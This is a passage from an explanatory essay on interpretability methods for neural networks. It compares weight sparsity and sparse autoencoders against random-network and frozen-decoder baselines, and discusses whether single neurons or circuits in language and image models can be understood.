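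These results are the most direct support for the old inference in a modern network. Weight sparsity made the surviving connections easier to explain, but at least 85% of them still had no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that a zero weight is trivially understood, so most of the parameters in a sparse model have an explanation. But the share of parameters explained mostly reflects the number of zeros. In a model with 99% zeros, it would be 99% even if nobody could explain a single working connection, and the rules that passed raise it to at most 99.15%.

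The method can also express only a limited range of ideas. Most of the rules look up one token or its neighbour, and none could express an idea such as "this passage refers to a person". The rules describe when a weight matters, but not what it does. The results also depend on which language model writes the rules. Changing it moved the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

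Judging by its activity, one neuron detects numbers. Its nine non-zero input weights give a more detailed account, with separate rules for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among others. Nine rules are few enough to list, but the same account of a dense neuron would have thousands of entries.

### Sparse activities instead of sparse weights

Sparse autoencoders are a more common tool, and they use the other kind of sparsity. Researchers leave the language model as it is, record the activities of one layer and train an autoencoder to copy them. It approximates each list of activities x as

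x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each d is a learned direction and most of the z's are zero. This is Olshausen and Field's sparse code with a network's activities in place of pixels. Many versions simply keep the k largest z's, following Makhzani and Frey.

In one typical autoencoder for Google's language model Gemma 2, each of the 73,728 features can have non-zero weights on all 2,304 channels of the layer, although only about 160 features, or 0.2%, are active at a time. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the passages of text that activate it most, rather than at its 2,304 weights. They usually have one language model describe what these passages have in common and another use the description to predict which new passages activate the feature. The accuracy of the predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

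In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared these scores between trained and random networks, a control like the random filters used for single-layer networks. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The smallest models showed a gap between the two versions, as did a one-layer transformer in earlier work. Scores were near chance in a control whose input was fresh noise for every token.

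Random weights can give readable features because text is already sparse. Any particular word occurs rarely, so the input to the first layer is roughly a sum of a few causes out of many, x = Dz. A random linear layer W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z

After a random layer, the same few causes are active, but in different directions. A sparse autoencoder can still find them, even though the layer has learned nothing. In small experiments, random non-linear layers even seemed to make some data sparser.

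Heap and colleagues were able to separate the trained and random models with a different measure, the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as features came to depend on more than one word, but stayed low in random models. The untrained networks therefore had the narrower features, so treating a narrow response as a sign of successful learning, as people do with small receptive fields, would have favored them over the trained networks.

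### Random directions as a baseline

A random language model is one possible control. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained language models and randomized the autoencoder instead. They also tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Each example was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 active features out of 3,200.

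When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance in the data. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features for every example, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, this type recovered 99.9%, while another type recovered only three of the 3,200 features and still explained about two-thirds of the variance. Explaining much of the variance is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features, as expected when the problem has no unique solution.

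For the language models, they fixed part of the autoencoder at random values and trained the rest. In the "frozen decoder" version, the directions d never change. In the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the "frozen encoder", the weights that determine when a feature responds stay random, apart from an adjustable threshold.

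The soft-frozen version performed nearly as well as the fully trained one. On Gemma 2, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for full training, and in another type of autoencoder its interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90. It also did about as well when researchers used its features to edit facts, for instance to change the model's output for Paris's country to Japan without changing its output for the language Parisians speak.

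That comparison is less damning because a soft-frozen direction is only partly random. A cosine of 0.8 lets it turn by 37 degrees, so up to 0.6 of its length can lie along a new direction, which leaves considerable room to learn. The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, and they did worse. They explained 58% and 60% of the variance and scored around 0.6 for editing, compared with editing scores of 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features had interpretability scores above 0.7.

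However, a fully random decoder was enough to do well on one common test, which measures how well the best single feature identifies a concept, such as the topic of a news story. In one setting, this frozen decoder and the fully trained version both scored 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck. The same problem affects figures that show a few attractive weight images hand-picked from thousands of units.

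Korznikov and colleagues criticize the tests, not sparse autoencoders as such. Clearly beating all three baselines would be stronger evidence that a method had learned real features.

### Sparse autoencoders for images

With photographs, a researcher can at least show where in the picture a feature is active. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) tested three types of sparse autoencoder on three image networks and three collections of photographs, for 27 combinations. They divided each picture into 16 squares and used one model to describe the squares in words. From these descriptions, a language model proposed what activated a feature and predicted its activity in the squares of other pictures. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

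The table averages their results over the nine combinations for each type.

| Type of autoencoder | Features active | Reconstruction (R²) | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with a penalty on activities | 50% | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Top-k | 20% | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.95 | 0.35 |

All three types copied the activities almost equally well, and their interpretability was low. Sparser activity did not reliably improve it. The sparsest type scored best, but the middle one scored much worse than the least sparse, which had half its features active. Across the 27 combinations, the interpretability score did not correlate strongly with any other commonly used measure, including one that Chiaburu and colleagues expected to measure the same thing.

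A low score can also come from the method, because a caption may leave out the visual detail that a feature responds to. The score does depend on the captions, since shuffling them reduced it from 0.35 to about zero in one test. In a small check against human judgement, people examined two features, one for branches and one for water. Over 14 pictures, their success correlated with the language model's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

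### The case for ordinary neurons

The belief that single neurons mix unrelated concepts motivates both sparse training and sparse autoencoders. In *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, Chan (2024) describes some of the evidence for this belief. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that neurons in image networks seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. In 2020, Geva and colleagues found that neurons in a small language model responded to about 3.6 recognisable patterns each.

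The architecture also affects how understandable neurons are. Researchers at Anthropic replaced the activation function in a language model with one they called SoLU, without requiring any weights to be zero. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60%, without loss of performance. However, the change may have hidden other features by making already obscure neurons even harder to understand.

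Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned this belief in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They report that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers give as sparse a description of its activity as sparse autoencoders do, and they trace circuits directly through those neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had argued for a similar conclusion.

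A network's activity can have a sparse description even if some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Suppose a neuron is active for both legal terms in contracts and chess moves in sports reports. Few texts contain both, so a circuit traced on one text would usually show the neuron responding to only one of them.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider et al., 2026) ties concepts to particular ranges of a neuron's activation instead of to the whole neuron. Changing only the relevant range damaged other concepts less than silencing the whole neuron did. But the more finely researchers divide a neuron, the easier it is to find a single role for each part, so a count of single-role parts would need to be compared with the same analysis of random combinations of neurons.

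Weight sparsity seems to help most with understanding the connections between units, and much less with working out what each unit responds to. In the SoLU model, most neurons seemed to have a clear explanation although no weight had to be zero, so a unit can be understandable without having few connections. Frankle and Bau had already found that setting more weights to zero produced no new units that matched concepts. But understanding the neurons doesn't make the connections clear. In the two dense models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested, hardly any single weight had a reliable explanation.

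### What takes the place of the weight image?

In a language model, the closest equivalent to a weight image is a list of the tokens that drive a first-layer unit. The two neurons that detect quotation marks in Gao and colleagues' model are easy to read this way. But the order of tokens in the vocabulary is arbitrary, so a unit's large weights cannot form a compact patch like a localised receptive field. A reader can only check how many tokens the unit responds to and whether their meanings are related. The measurements on random networks show that a short list does not prove that the unit has learned anything.

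For deeper units, researchers mostly rely on passages of text with the active tokens highlighted. Like an average of a digit unit's top images, these passages include whatever usually accompanies the feature. Unlike a weight image, a written description predicts activity on new text, so it can be wrong. But given the random baselines, a good prediction score shows only that the description fits the feature, not that training produced the feature or that the network uses it.

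A wiring diagram of a weight-sparse model can partly do what the weight image did for a single unit. It shows each connection and its sign, and a reader can follow a signal from the input to the prediction. Its weakness is the selection of nodes. A commenter on Drori's post proposes removing random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets chosen to do as much harm as possible, and seeing whether the circuit still works. This test is stricter than removing all the outside nodes at once, because a circuit that depends on one exact set of removals would fail it. The commenter suspects that circuits traced through ordinary neurons have this problem too, but this has not been checked.
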